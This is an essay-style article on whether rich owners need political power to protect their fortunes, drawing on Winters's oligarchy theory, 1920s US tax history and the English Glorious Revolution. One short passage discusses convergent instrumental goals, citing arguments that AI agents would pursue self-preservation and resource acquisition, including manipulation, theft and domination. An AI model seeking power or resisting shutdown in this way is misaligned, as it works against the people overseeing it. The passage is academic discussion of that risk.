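# Whether Protecting a Large Fortune Requires Political Power

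## Why fortunes need protection and what counts as political power

Wealth defence is everything a rich person or group does to stop others from taking their assets and income. Owners have used guards, lawyers, bribes, foreign bank accounts, seats in parliament and private armies. Political writers have long disagreed about whether owners need political power to protect their wealth. Some argue that no large fortune is safe unless its owner can shape or control the state. Others argue that impartial courts and officials make such control unnecessary, and still others that owners who seek it endanger their wealth by making enemies. Since the late 2000s, artificial intelligence researchers have raised a related question about software agents that gather resources.

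The disagreement begins with what ownership is. Owning a factory means having a claim to it that other people respect, or that someone can make them respect. In *Why the Rich May Favor Poor Protection of Property Rights*, the economist Konstantin Sonin (2002) describes a Russian case in which a company had a claim without control. By his account, the conglomerate Alfa Group bought 40 percent of the oil company TNK at auction, then fought in court for two years to gain control of one part of it, Nizhnevartovskneftegaz. Alfa kept its shares while the case ran, but the managers of Nizhnevartovskneftegaz sold all its property, including its licences, to newly created firms.

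In countries with dependable courts, the state is the main enforcer of property claims. The political scientist Jeffrey Winters, whose theory of oligarchy treats wealth defence as the motive that very rich people share, described how this came about in a 2011 essay for The American Interest. For most of history, he writes, rich men armed themselves or ruled directly. The modern state then turned their individual claims into legal rights, and in exchange they disarmed and submitted, at least in theory, to the same laws as everyone else. This arrangement depends on the rule of law, which means that courts and officials apply the same rules to everyone, including rulers.

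### The threats

Private theft, the most familiar danger, rarely destroys a large fortune. Rivals are more dangerous because they can use hired force, friendly judges or disloyal managers. Rulers can go further still, since they can use the law to nationalise a company, cancel its licence or prosecute its owner. When a state or a powerful rival takes property without full compensation, this is called expropriation.

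Taxation takes a share of income or wealth under general rules. To the owner it is a loss to defend against, whether or not it is just, and it can grow quickly. Winters notes in The American Interest that the top rate of American income tax rose from 7 percent in 1915 to 77 percent in 1918. Revolution is rarer than the other threats and usually worse, because it removes both the government that recognised the owner's title and any officials the owner had befriended.

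The threats call for different defences. A guard can stop a burglar but not a tax assessment, and a court that restrains a business rival may not restrain the president who appoints its judges. Wealth defence includes property defence, which protects ownership against theft or seizure, and income defence, which limits taxes and other claims on what the wealth yields. An owner whose property is secure can still have a great deal to gain from income defence.

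### Political means of defence

Owners can meet these threats through politics, and the means form a ladder, ordered by how much control each gives:

1. Paying officials for protection. The owner bribes a police chief or a tax inspector, who leaves the property alone. The protection covers what that official decides and may end when he loses his post.
2. Lobbying and funding. The owner pays lobbyists, parties, candidates or research institutes in the hope of changing a law or its enforcement.
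3. Owning media or placing allies. When Russian business groups fought over a large stake in the telecommunications holding Svyazinvest in 1997, both sides used newspapers, television programmes and officials up to the prime minister, according to Sonin.
4. Holding office. The owner becomes a mayor, senator, minister or president.
5. Commanding force. The owner keeps a militia or controls the state's own troops.

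Political influence is the ability to change what a state decides without holding authority in it, for example through bribes or lobbying. Political power is authority over state decisions or armed force, such as holding office or commanding troops, either in person or through dependants. A newspaper owner can frighten a minister but cannot sign a decree for him. The owner has power through a dependant if the minister owes him his career and would lose it by disobeying, but has influence at most if the minister merely agrees with him. Outsiders often cannot tell these cases apart, so any count of politically powerful rich people will be rough.

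Some of these means, such as bribes, protect only the owner who uses them, while others, such as better courts, also protect that owner's competitors. In a model built by Sonin, people below a certain level of wealth want full public protection. Those above it prefer courts that work badly, even though they have more to lose, and the richer they are, the worse they want the courts to be. Each person in the model divides their wealth between consumption, productive capital and private protection, which can mean a security firm, a lawyer or a corrupt tie to an official. Where public protection is weak, private protection also lets its owner take capital from others. A parameter θ measures how much private protection matters. At θ = 0, the state protects everyone fully and private protection achieves nothing. People spend in proportion to their wealth, and their capital after all the taking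 is proportional to wealth raised to the power 1 + θ. At θ = 1, someone with twice as much wealth as a neighbour ends up with four times as much capital. The result assumes that the means of defending property can also be used to take it. That assumption fits the Russia of the 1990s, which Sonin had in mind, better than it fits a country where lawyers can defend a title to property but cannot easily steal one.

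### Means outside politics

Exit means protecting wealth by moving it, or oneself, out of a government's reach. It works well for money but badly for mines and farmland. In FORO's *Beyond Elites* (2025), an interview, Winters cites estimates that owners hold between $30 trillion and $40 trillion in offshore secrecy jurisdictions, though secrecy prevents anyone from checking the figure closely. He adds that powerful states could close these havens but don't, and concludes that only the political strength of the rich can explain why. That conclusion seems too strong, because closing a haven takes cooperation among governments, some of which gain from attracting the money. But if he is even partly right, owners who rely on exit also rely on political work done by other owners.

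Owners often combine concealment with exit, but they can also hide income at home. Winters writes in The American Interest that Americans who made more than $1 million a year filed tax returns in 1921 at a tenth of the 1916 rate. He calls this a tax strike and says it mixed legal avoidance with outright evasion, though the filing figures alone don't show how much of each occurred.

Diversification spreads a fortune across assets or countries where losses are unlikely to happen at the same time. This reduces the chance of ruin but doesn't change the average loss. Suppose two countries each have an independent 5 percent chance of confiscating an owner's property in a given year. An owner with everything in one country has a 5 percent chance of losing it all that year. With half in each, the chance of losing everything falls to 0.25 percent, while the chance of losing exactly half is 9.5 percent.

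An owner can also keep a low profile. Winters says in FORO that most very rich people have understood that visibility is risky, because an openly dominant rich man gives people who feel oppressed by an impersonal system somebody to be angry at. A low profile is hard to combine with the upper rungs of the ladder, since a senator, for example, cannot be obscure.

Finally, an owner may use the asset up. Bohn and Deacon (1997), in *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources*, compared countries and found that less secure ownership was associated with shrinking forest cover. Their explanation is that someone who may lose a forest next year has good reason to cut it now. They found that oil extraction, however, was slower where ownership was less secure, apparently because a well needs heavy investment before it yields anything, and insecure owners will not invest.

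### Necessary, worthwhile or merely affordable

Arguments about wealth and power often fail to separate three claims. The strongest is that political power is necessary, so an owner without it will eventually lose a large fortune. A weaker claim is that seeking power protects a fortune better than spending the same money and effort in some other way. The weakest is that wealth enables its owner to gain power. The English political theorist James Harrington wrote in the 1650s that inequality of estates must bring inequality of power. His claim is about the power the rich can get, and it leaves open whether they need that power to protect their fortunes.

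Each claim requires different evidence. A count of billionaires in parliament is evidence that they can afford political power, but the count would be the same if they had all run for office out of vanity or conviction. Showing that power is worth its cost requires comparing owners who sought it with similar owners who spent their money on lawyers or foreign accounts.

A few old fortunes whose owners never held power may not be enough to refute necessity, although it looks the easiest of the three to refute. Other people may be protecting those owners. Winters uses "oligarchs" to mean people whose fortunes are large enough to serve as a political resource in their own defence, and he says in FORO that some of them stay passive and let others spend the time and money. So power might be unnecessary for any particular rich person and still necessary for the rich as a group.

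### What protection is worth

Whether power is worth its cost depends on how much danger it removes. Bohn and Deacon describe an investor who discounts future income at a rate r and each year has a probability π of losing the whole investment. Each further year of waiting multiplies the value of a dollar by (1 − π)/(1 + r), so the risk of losing ownership works like a higher discount rate. Their π covers private theft, unexpected taxes and capricious courts as well as outright seizure.

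Now suppose that the risk never changes. Let an asset yield y a year for ever, and let h be the seizure hazard, the chance per year that the owner loses the asset to expropriation. The probability of still owning it after t years is e^(−ht), and a dollar that arrives then is worth e^(−rt) today. Multiplying the two and adding up over all future time gives the value of the asset:

V = y/(r + h)

At a discount rate of 5 percent, protection that cuts the hazard from 5 percent to 1 percent raises the value from 10y to 16.7y, a gain of 67 percent. Protection that cuts the hazard from 0.1 percent to zero raises the value from 19.6y to 20y, a gain of 2 percent. These numbers are invented for illustration, and the formula assumes a constant hazard and no growth in the yield.

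Protection is worth buying when it raises V by more than it costs. If the cost recurs every year, the owner in the dangerous country could spend as much as 40 percent of the asset's income on protection and still gain, while the owner in the safe country could spend about 2 percent. On a fortune that yields $50 million a year, 2 percent is about $1 million, which pays for some lobbying. Political spending can therefore be rational in a safe country, but security gives the owner little reason to take on an expensive or dangerous form of power. If holding office makes the owner a target, it raises h and is not worth buying as defence at any price. A more patient owner, with a lower r, gains more from the same cut in h.

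A tax at rate t on the yield replaces y in the formula with (1 − t)y. With r at 5 percent and no hazard, a 30 percent tax lowers the asset's value from 20y to 14y, a bigger loss than a 1 percent yearly chance of seizure would cause. Owners whose property is secure may therefore have far more at stake in income defence than in property defence.

The hazard h is hard to estimate. Analysts often measure political risk by the extra interest that a government pays on its bonds, and add it to the discount rate. *Political Risk and International Valuation* calls this approach flawed because the extra interest also reflects other risks. Bohn and Deacon estimated an index of ownership security from a country's type of regime and amount of political violence. Their index gives every owner in a country the same figure, but an owner who seeks power is trying to get a lower hazard than other owners face.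 An owner's record of avoiding seizure is also weak evidence of a low hazard, because at 1 percent a year about three fortunes in four would last thirty years without any seizure. A constant h also averages out the periods of greatest danger. Winters says in FORO that oligarchs are most vulnerable during economic collapse, war and mass protest.

### Convergent instrumental goals

A convergent instrumental goal is something useful for reaching many different final goals, so agents with different aims may all pursue it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard statement. His human example, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), is filing a tax return, which hardly anyone values for its own sake, but neglecting it causes trouble that gets in the way of most other things a person wants. His list for artificial agents includes self-preservation and acquiring resources, some of which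 could go into defences. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had argued along similar lines, and Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) lists trade, manipulation, theft and domination among the ways such systems would be motivated to take what others have. The idea is useful for studying AI because researchers may not know an agent's final goals, but they can still predict some of its behaviour if nearly all final goals make the same intermediate ones useful. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) notes that power had little explicit role in the early papers but became central in later work. Others doubt the inference, including Thorstad (2026), who argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that a thing's usefulness for many goals does not show that agents will pursue it. Rich people offer a partial test of the idea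 because they want very different things and nearly all of them want to keep their money.

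## The view that no large fortune is safe without political action

Jeffrey Winters gives the fullest modern statement of this view in *Oligarchy* (2011). He argues that wealth gives an oligarch power but also puts him in danger from people who want to take it. The oligarch can defend himself by using that wealth to pay for soldiers, lawyers or politicians. Winters concludes that very rich people share the political aim of protecting their wealth, even if they have never met and dislike one another's opinions.

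Winters limits the shared aim to money. He writes in The American Interest that the rich disagree about abortion or immigration as much as anyone else, but hold something close to a veto over threats to concentrated wealth. Poor people have the numbers, but they must organise, and stay organised for years, before their combined money counts for much, whereas a single oligarch can act alone. His Material Power Index sets the average American in the bottom 90 percent at 1. Measured by income, people just above that group score between 4 and 7, while the top 0.1 percent score from 125 to about 10,300. He concedes that no formula converts money into political results, and that a billion dollars may not buy a thousand times as much power as a million. The index therefore measures what the rich could spend on politics, and showing what they win requires separate evidence.

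Winters thus holds that political action is necessary, at least for the rich as a group. In his theory, whether they must also govern depends on who supplies the force that protects property.

### Four kinds of oligarchy

Winters sorts oligarchies by whether the rich command armed force themselves, and by whether they act separately or through common institutions.

In a warring oligarchy, rich men are armed and each fends for himself. Winters's *Oligarchy in the U.S.A* describes medieval Europe this way, with the rich building castles and raising private armies against each other and against peasants who might come for their vaults. In a ruling oligarchy, the rich still command force but govern jointly and restrain one another by rules. The Roman Republic is the clearest case. The political scientist Peter Hägel, reviewing *Oligarchy* for La Vie des idées, summarises Winters as arguing that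 Rome's complicated offices served mainly to stop any one oligarch from ruling alone, while all of them went on drawing income from land that slaves worked. The arrangement collapsed when generals such as Julius Caesar gained personal command of large parts of the army.

In a sultanistic oligarchy, one ruler controls the means of force and other rich people depend on him for protection. Suharto ruled Indonesia this way for three decades. According to Winters, the wealthy deserted him once his children's looting began to endanger everyone else's property.

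In a civil oligarchy, such as the United States, the rich have exchanged their weapons for legal rights and do not need to rule. When they do run for office, Winters attributes it mostly to vanity, citing Michael Bloomberg, Ross Perot and Mitt Romney. Because the courts already protect ownership, the rich turn to income defence, mainly against taxes. On this view, a fight like California's 2026 vote on a wealth tax is the form wealth defence takes in a civil oligarchy.

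Hägel objects that the four types describe how the rich behave under different conditions better than they explain why one type gives way to another, and says Winters knows he has no theory of this change. Hägel suggests looking at the kind of property the rich own. He cites the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that elites accept mass democracy more readily once their fortunes have moved from land into assets that are harder for a government to redistribute. If they are right, the political defence a fortune needs depends partly on whether its owner can move it out of a government's reach, and Winters's two distinctions don't account for this.

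### The American income tax, 1894 to 1926

Winters's main evidence about civil oligarchy is the early history of the federal income tax. In 1894 Congress passed a tax that reached only about 0.1 percent of citizens, according to figures in The American Interest. Its targets hired teams of lawyers, who challenged it in the Supreme Court and won by five votes to four. The Sixteenth Amendment overcame that ruling in 1913, and Congress taxed the rich again. According to American Heritage's *The Income Tax And How It Grew*, the new tax was expected to reach about 1 percent of the population, including dependants, but reached fewer people. The top rate rose to 77 percent during the First World War.

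According to Winters, oligarchs backed up their tax strike by pressing legislators to lower the top rate and collect more from the merely affluent. Between 1916 and 1925, tax filings by the rich were down by half on average, and in 1921, the worst year, they stood at 19 percent of their 1916 level. Over the same period, filings by the affluent rose 32 percent. Ogden Mills, a Republican congressman from New York, complained that a 65 percent rate on the rich in 1921 had brought in no more revenue than a 10 percent rate had in 1916. Congress cut taxes in 1921, 1924 and 1926, lowering the top rate to 25 percent.

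Winters thinks that the government could have hired more investigators but gave in instead. He also uses the episode to challenge a common explanation, that the poor lose fights over economic policy because they vote less and have less education and political skill. The affluent had plenty of education and skill, and they outnumbered the oligarchs by about a hundred to one. He infers that they lost because each had so much less money to fight with.

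This reading depends on why the filings fell. The sharp recession of 1920 and 1921 came too late to explain the whole decline, though it must have lowered many top incomes. *Cutting Marginal Tax Rates* (Smiley 1996), an article for a libertarian foundation, reports that returns showing between $500,000 and $1 million fell from 376 in 1916 to 178 in 1918, and those between $250,000 and $500,000 fell from 1,141 to 629. These declines came during the war, while tax rates were rising and before the recession. Inflation makes the drop more striking, because prices rose more than 60 percent from 1916 to 1921, which should have pushed more people into the top classes.

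The counts have another weakness as evidence of a strike. Winters's percentages, like Smiley's, appear to compare the number of returns in each income class, so a man whose reported income fell from $1.1 million to $900,000 would drop out of the million-dollar class even if he still filed every year.

He could bring that about legally by buying state and city bonds, whose interest the federal government did not tax. Financial History (2022) quotes the taxation expert Roy Blakey, who thought that nobody in a 73 percent or even a 58 percent bracket would buy a railway bond paying 10 percent while tax-exempt bonds paid 5. After tax, the railway bond left its owner 2.7 percent at the 73 percent rate and 4.2 percent at the 58 percent rate, both less than the exempt bond paid. At the 25 percent rate of 1926, it would have left him 7.5 percent. When William Rockefeller, the brother of John D., died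 in 1922, he held less than $7 million in Standard Oil bonds and over $44 million in wholly tax-exempt securities, according to a report by Treasury Secretary Andrew Mellon that Smiley cites. The Harvard Crimson's *Reduction of Sur Tax Rates Next Step*, written during the controversy, held that only a constitutional amendment would close this route.

Smiley and Keehn (1995), in *Federal Personal Income Tax Policy in the 1920s*, argue that Congress cut rates largely to reduce this kind of avoidance, and that the cuts worked. Winters relies on the same study for his claim that the rich resumed filing once their taxes fell. They agree on much of what happened, but Winters sees the cuts as the government capitulating to a strike, while Smiley and Keehn see them as an adjustment to a tax that investors had learned to avoid.

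Another finding fits neither account well. Romer and Romer (2014), in *The Incentive Effects of Marginal Tax Rates*, compared narrow income groups between the wars and found that higher tax rates reduced reported income, but not by much. Even a weak response can have a large effect when rates change as much as they did between 1915 and 1918, when the amount a top earner kept from an extra dollar fell from 93 cents to 23. If, for illustration, reported income falls by 0.2 percent for each 1 percent fall in the amount kept, it would have dropped by about a quarter. That would have shrunk the top income classes considerably, but Winters's figure of a 90 percent fall in filings above $1 million is hard to explain unless the recession or something else contributed.

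Buying a tax-exempt bond is hardly a political act, and Rockefeller needed no favour from any official to do it. Yet when hundreds of rich people bought these bonds, the high tax rates raised less money, which gave Congress a reason to lower the rates. The rich could therefore have secured much of the tax cut by managing their own investments, which is more like moving money out of a tax's reach than using political influence.

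Many of the people who lobbied for the 1926 cut were not oligarchs. In *The Social Origins of the Texas Tax Club Movement, 1924–1925*, Martin (2013) studied more than two hundred local clubs that campaigned for Mellon's plan. Observers at the time and historians since have credited the clubs with winning over important members of Congress. Bank presidents made up 76 percent of the people who chaired the clubs' meetings, and other bank officers and directors made up another 17 percent. Hardly any of them can have gained personally, since fewer than 188 taxpayers in all of Texas would have benefited from the cut in the top rate. The bankers wanted to hurt a competitor, the new federal land banks, which also lent to farmers. The land banks raised money by issuing tax-exempt bonds, which were worth less to investors when the top rate was lower. The clubs spread fastest in Texas and Iowa, the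 two states where land banks had lent the most, and Martin cites this against earlier historians' view that eastern financiers controlled the clubs.

Mellon poses a different difficulty for Winters, whose civil oligarchs have no need to hold office. Mellon designed the tax cuts as a government official, and he was one of the richest men in America. According to Tax Notes, Congress worked under his guidance when it lowered income tax rates, abolished the tax on excess profits and gutted the estate tax. The case might therefore support a stronger claim than Winters makes, though Mellon also had help from the bankers Martin describes, whose interests were quite different.

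The cuts also probably did not shift the burden onto the affluent during the 1920s. In Smiley's figures, taxpayers reporting $1 million or more paid 5.75 percent of all personal income tax in 1923 and 15.9 percent in 1927, while the share paid by those reporting $25,000 or less fell from 36 percent to 13 percent. Part of the change came from the stock market boom and higher personal exemptions, so it does not prove that lower rates made the rich pay more. But it is the opposite of what one would expect from Winters's account. His claim fits the 1940s better, when wartime taxation reached ordinary wage earners.

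The low top rate lasted until 1931. It rose to 63 percent in 1932 and 94 percent in 1944, stayed around 90 percent until 1964, and did not fall below 70 percent until the 1980s. Winters says this happened because depression and war weaken oligarchs, who then needed decades to recover. That is possible, but a veto that fails for half a century, much of it in peacetime and under governments of both parties, is weak. The period also shows the difference between income defence and property defence, since the rich lost the fight over taxes but kept their property. By Winters's own figures, the real incomes of the very richest families were 20 percent lower in 1955 than in 1915–20, but he adds that the rich went on living in luxury.

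### The wealth defence industry

The financial crisis of 2008 did not at first end the low tax rates oligarchs had won under George W. Bush, as it should have if crises weaken oligarchs. Winters attributes this to the wealth defence industry, the lawyers, accountants, wealth managers and lobbyists who are paid to protect very large fortunes. The industry took shape in the 1960s and 1970s. Some of its members reduce what clients owe under the existing tax code. Others add favourable clauses to the code and block changes that threaten their clients, using arguments supplied by think tanks.

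One of its products is the tax opinion letter, in which a law firm or accountancy explains why a transaction lawfully reduces a client's tax. Winters writes that a letter can cost up to $3 million and that part of its purpose is to discourage the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, from prosecuting. His example is a Senate investigation of the accounting firm KPMG, which sold tax shelters to 350 clients between 1997 and 2001. The shelters created false losses of $8.4 billion, and the average client saved $8.3 million in tax. KPMG had calculated beforehand that its fees would exceed any fine for failing to disclose the shelters.

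Winters measures the industry's success by effective rates, the share of income that people actually pay in tax. He reports in The American Interest that oligarchs paid about 55 percent in the 1970s, when the top published rate was 70 percent, and that the 400 highest earners paid 16.5 percent in 2007, when the top published rate was 35 percent. If the rich had kept paying the same fraction of the published rate, they would have paid about 27.5 percent in 2007. By this rough estimate, the lower published rate accounts for 27.5 points of the fall, and everything that widened the gap between published and effective rates, including lower rates on capital gains, accounts for the other 11. This suggests that acts of Congress mattered more than clever accountancy, which supports Winters's argument to the extent that Congress acted under pressure from the rich. The tax figures cannot establish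 that it did.

In his second book on the subject, *The Blind Spot* (2026), Winters claims that the rich now dominate through democracy, where earlier oligarchs relied on force and fear. He accepts that American elections are real. But he thinks that the framers of the Constitution built in safeguards for concentrated wealth, and that political arguments are now mostly between groups of ordinary people and don't address the distribution of wealth. In Democracy Now!'s *How Oligarchs Dominate Our Democracies*, an interview about the book, he calls the result "participatory inequality". He says that the richest Roman senators had about 16,000 times the wealth of an average inhabitant of the empire, while the average member of the Forbes 400 list of the richest Americans has about 140,000 times that of the median American. The comparison shows that democracy has not stopped fortunes from growing,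 but it doesn't show whether the rich prevented voters from acting or most voters cared more about other things.

The book's account of the industry is easier to check. According to a review in the British magazine Prospect, Winters finds that the industry makes its clients' affairs too complex to trace, lobbies to keep them secret, and places tax lawyers in government departments. His main example is Castle Bank in the Bahamas. In 1973 an IRS investigator named Richard Jaffe obtained the bank's secret client list, which included Henry Ford II and the hotel billionaire Abram Pritzker. That May, President Nixon chose a tax lawyer, Donald Alexander, to run the IRS. Alexander cut its intelligence budget, put Jaffe through a series of inquiries, and in less than four years stopped all but one of 483 criminal tax cases being prepared against oligarchs.

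If the bank's clients had arranged Alexander's appointment, they would have held political power through a dependant. If they only benefited from a commissioner who disliked aggressive policing, they had luck, or at most influence. A more recent case is similarly ambiguous. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to create a register of who really owns companies, but Winters told Democracy Now! that the Treasury exempted 99.9 percent of them in March 2025. The exemption gave secrecy to owners who wanted it, but it also spared a great many small businesses unwanted paperwork.

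### Whether wealth defence is too narrow a motive

Hägel's main criticism in La Vie des idées is that Winters assumes the motive he needs to prove. Early chiefs and medieval lords had both wealth and armed men, but a chief may gather wealth to pay his fighters and stay alive. In that case wealth is a means to power, and the theory has the relation backwards. Hägel finds the same gap in the chapters on Suharto and Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore, and says Winters recognizes the problem but doesn't solve it.

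He also doubts that the very rich cancel one another out on every issue except wealth. The Koch brothers and George Soros backed opposite sides in American politics, but no rival billionaire opposed Christoph Blocher in Switzerland, Frank Stronach in Austria or Bidzina Ivanishvili in Georgia when they went into politics. Rich people who use their money to promote their values may change a democracy more than those who only want lower taxes.

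Winters can reply that he is describing the one motive all rich people share, and that each of them may have others. A chief who wants gold to pay soldiers still has to keep other people from taking it. This seems a good answer about the need for protection, since an undefended fortune is in the same danger whatever its owner wants it for. It is less useful for interpreting what rich people do. If a billionaire runs for office out of conviction, the campaign is not evidence that the fortune needed defending, and Winters partly concedes this when he calls such campaigns vanity.

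Winters's own material also suggests that wealth defence unites the rich less than he claims. *Oligarchy in the U.S.A* describes a fight over the American estate tax. Many people worth between $5 million and $15 million wanted a threshold high enough to exempt them, and would accept a higher rate on estates above it. The very richest wanted no tax at all or, failing that, a low rate, even if it meant a low threshold. Both groups were defending their wealth, and each was ready to do so at the other's expense. The rich are more likely to unite against confiscation, which threatens them all, than in a dispute over how to divide a tax.

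### Whether anything could count against the thesis

Hägel asks when a political system would not be an oligarchy under Winters's definitions. If oligarchy means the politics of wealth defence by the rich, every country with rich people seems to qualify. He would reserve the word for cases like Italy under Silvio Berlusconi, who used his companies to become prime minister and then used the office to defend and enlarge his fortune. Where the rich merely gain considerable control over their taxes, Hägel prefers the term "oligarchic elements".

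The claim that large fortunes need political action has a similar weakness if hiring a tax lawyer counts as political action. Practically everyone with a large fortune hires one, so almost no surviving fortune could be a counterexample.

The best reply extends what Winters says about offshore havens, since a lawyer's opinion letter defending a tax shelter is worthless once Congress bans the shelter. This is a fair point about the industry, but it shows only that the client benefits from politics. It does not show that the client has taken political action or that the fortune would be lost without such action. The thesis is easier to test if political action means only attempts to change what the state decides. That definition includes lobbying and the lawsuit that overturned the tax of 1894, but not buying a municipal bond or claiming an existing deduction.

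Winters's theory has testable implications. If it is correct, the rich will take up arms again when a state stops protecting property. According to The American Interest, Winters asserts that they always do. The richest will also pay lower effective tax rates than the merely affluent, as they did in 2007, when by Winters's figures the top 400 paid less than 17 percent and the top 1 percent paid nearly 24 percent. Finally, people with wealth but no say in government will lose their wealth. Hägel points out that some of the wealthiest residents of classical Athens were metics, foreigners who lived in the city without citizenship. Their fortunes are evidence against a strict version of the thesis unless the citizens who ruled Athens had their own reasons to protect those fortunes.

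## The view that impersonal law protects fortunes whose owners hold no power

Even Winters accepts that the rich in a civil oligarchy do not need to govern, because the courts protect their property. Other scholars go further, arguing that good institutions can replace personal power, so that an owner with no friends in government is about as safe as one with many. They have to explain why a state strong enough to protect a fortune would not take it. Economists call a promise credible when the person who makes it will still have reason to keep it later, even in a war or with an empty treasury. Reputation gives a ruler some reason to keep his word, since lenders avoid a king who cheats. But Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants could lend to him on a larger scale.

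### How English kings lost the ability to break promises

*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast 1989) is the best-known account of a ruler becoming able to make credible promises. It compares England before and after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary.

The Stuart kings, who came to the throne in 1603, usually spent more than they received and took part of the difference from people with money. In 1617 James I borrowed almost £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent. He paid the first year's interest, refused to repay the principal, and then forced the lenders to renew the loan every year while paying them nothing. The Crown cut the rate to 8 percent in 1624 and did not repay the loan until 1628. When it demanded another loan in 1626, it jailed some who refused or marked them for military service abroad. In 1640 the government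 seized £130,000 in bullion that merchants had stored in the Tower of London for safety, which caused many bankruptcies.

The courts could do little to protect property from the king. He could dismiss judges at will, and the Stuarts dismissed two chief justices for ruling against them. The king could also bring a dispute before the Star Chamber, a royal court with the power to reverse judgments against him. Property rights existed in English law throughout the period, and in 1624 Parliament banned the sale of monopolies over existing trades, but nobody could make the king obey these rules.

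After 1688, Parliament could constrain the king. It alone could authorise new taxes, and it could now audit how the government spent them. Removing a judge now took a criminal conviction or a vote of both houses. Parliament's supporters had also removed two kings within forty years, so William had reason to take the threat of removal seriously. In exchange for these limits, Parliament voted him enough revenue to govern and to fight France. North and Weingast give this bargain considerable weight, because a king who had lost his old powers but was still short of money would have kept looking for ways around the rules.

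Parliament might then have seized people's property itself, and North and Weingast accept that its motives were no better than the king's. They argue that Parliament was restrained because no branch of government could act alone. Only the Crown could propose spending, only Parliament could grant the money, and independent courts applied the law. The king's opponents had also dismantled the royal administration that enforced his changes to property rights, and many interest groups would have fought any attempt to rebuild it.

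### What lenders were willing to risk

North and Weingast test their argument on government borrowing, because a lender has to judge whether the state will still keep its word years later. In 1688 the government owed about £1 million, or 2 to 3 percent of national income. By 1697, after a long war with France, it owed nearly £17 million, about 40 percent of national income, and by 1720 it owed £54 million.

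Interest rates fell as the debt grew. Before the Revolution the Crown could borrow only small sums for short periods, at 6 to 30 percent. Its first long-term loans in the early 1690s cost as much as 14 percent, those of the late 1690s between 6 and 8 percent, and those of the 1730s only 3 percent. If lenders had remained as wary as before, the additional borrowing should have raised the rate.

The structure of the loans also protected lenders. Parliament assigned a specific tax to pay the interest on each new long-term loan. In 1694 the subscribers to one large loan formed the Bank of England, which managed the government's loan accounts and could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's consent. If the government had stopped paying interest to the Bank, the Bank would have had to stop its own payments, and the government would have lost its main source of new loans.

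These figures do not isolate the effect of the constitution. In March 1694 Parliament approved one loan at 14 percent and another at 8 percent, so the terms of a loan must have mattered as well as trust in the government. The formula V = y/(r + h) shows roughly what the lower rate implies. Someone who pays £100 for a permanent income of £8 accepts r + h = 8 percent. Suppose the same lender would have taken 4 percent from a perfectly safe borrower, which is roughly what the Dutch were paying before the Revolution. The other 4 points then represent a yearly hazard of losing the loan. The 3 percent rate of the 1730s leaves almost no room for hazard. But 3 percent is also less than the Dutch had paid, so the return lenders wanted from a safe borrower had probably fallen too, perhaps for reasons unrelated to Parliament.

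Loans to the state are also an unusual kind of property. North and Weingast treat the safety of these loans as part of a wider commitment to private rights, and point to the growth of private finance. Trade in short-dated securities rose from about £300,000 a year in the early 1690s to £11 million in the early 1710s. They concede that the common law could plausibly have restrained the Stuarts eventually without a revolution, but reply that borrowing changed too much and too suddenly to fit that account. The argument is convincing for public debt, since nothing before 1688 resembles what followed, but it depends much more on inference for land and trade.

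### From privileges to rules for everyone

The Revolution first gave security to the small part of the population that had representatives in Parliament. North and Weingast later worked with the economist John Joseph Wallis on how protection for insiders can become protection for everyone. In *Violence and Social Orders* (2009), the three argue that most states in history have kept the peace by handing out privileges. A powerful man receives a monopoly or a tract of land, and he does not fight because a war would destroy the income from it. He keeps his property as long as the ruling coalition needs him, so an owner in such a state needs power or a patron who has it.

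In what they call an open access order, a person's rights no longer depend on who he is. Anyone who meets the stated conditions can start a company or a political party, or take a dispute to court. English company law changed in this way. In the eighteenth century, a business needed a royal charter or its own act of Parliament to become a corporation, but from 1844 most businesses could register instead, and their founders did not need political connections.

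North, Wallis and Weingast think that insiders take the first steps towards impersonal law for their own benefit. An insider who falls from favour may lose a privilege he holds personally, and may be unable to sell it beforehand. A right that any holder can enforce is worth more to him, because he can sell it and it survives his disgrace. Members of an elite therefore have reason to turn their privileges into rights among themselves. Extending those rights to outsiders becomes possible when law binds the elite, organisations outlive their members, and the armed forces are under unified political control. The theory is better at describing the countries that made this change than at predicting which others will.

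Owners also lose from the shift to impersonal law, because competitors can enter an economy in which nobody needs a patron. A monopolist who loses his charter may keep legal title to all his warehouses while his fortune shrinks.

### Owners who defend one another

Even without reliable courts, owners who hold no power may be safe if they have reason to defend one another. *Political Economy of Redistribution* (Diermeier, Egorov and Sonin, 2017) models a group that votes repeatedly on how to divide its wealth. In the model, members who cannot block a vote on their own may still refuse to help take another member's property, because they expect theirs to be taken next.

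In the simplest example, five owners hold ten indivisible units of wealth. Owners 1 to 4 hold one, two, three and four units. Owner 5 has nothing, but only he can propose a change, and he can veto any change. A proposal needs three votes, including his. If it passes, the new division becomes the starting point for the next round. An owner who would neither gain nor lose from a proposal votes for it.

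If there were only one round, Owner 5 would take everything from Owners 3 and 4. Owners 1 and 2 would lose nothing and vote yes, and he would end up with seven units. But in the next round Owners 3 and 4 would have nothing left to lose, so they would vote with him to take the last three units from Owners 1 and 2. Owners 1 and 2 foresee this, so they vote no in the first round.

Some redistribution still happens. The division becomes stable only when three of the four owners without a veto hold equal amounts and the fourth has nothing. In one such outcome, Owners 1, 2 and 3 have three units each, Owner 5, who holds the veto, has one, and Owner 4 has nothing. Suppose Owner 5 now tries to rob Owner 1. He can count on Owner 4's vote, but he also needs the vote of Owner 2 or Owner 3. Both refuse, even if he offers one of them a share, because they can foresee that the robbery would leave two owners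 with nothing, who could then join Owner 5 in taking everything from the others.

If Owner 1 has a veto too, a change still requires three votes, but nobody can take his wealth without his consent, so he no longer has a reason to protect Owners 2 and 3. He and Owner 5 need only one more vote, which Owner 4 will sell them for a single unit. Owners 2 and 3 then lose most of what they have.

Raising the number of votes needed from three to four can also do harm. Two owners can then block a change, so Owners 1 and 2 can protect each other and abandon Owner 3. The table gives one possible outcome in each case, and the last two rows start from the stable division in the second row.

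| Division of wealth | Owner 1 | Owner 2 | Owner 3 | Owner 4 | Owner 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Stable division, three votes needed | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| After Owner 1 gains a veto | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
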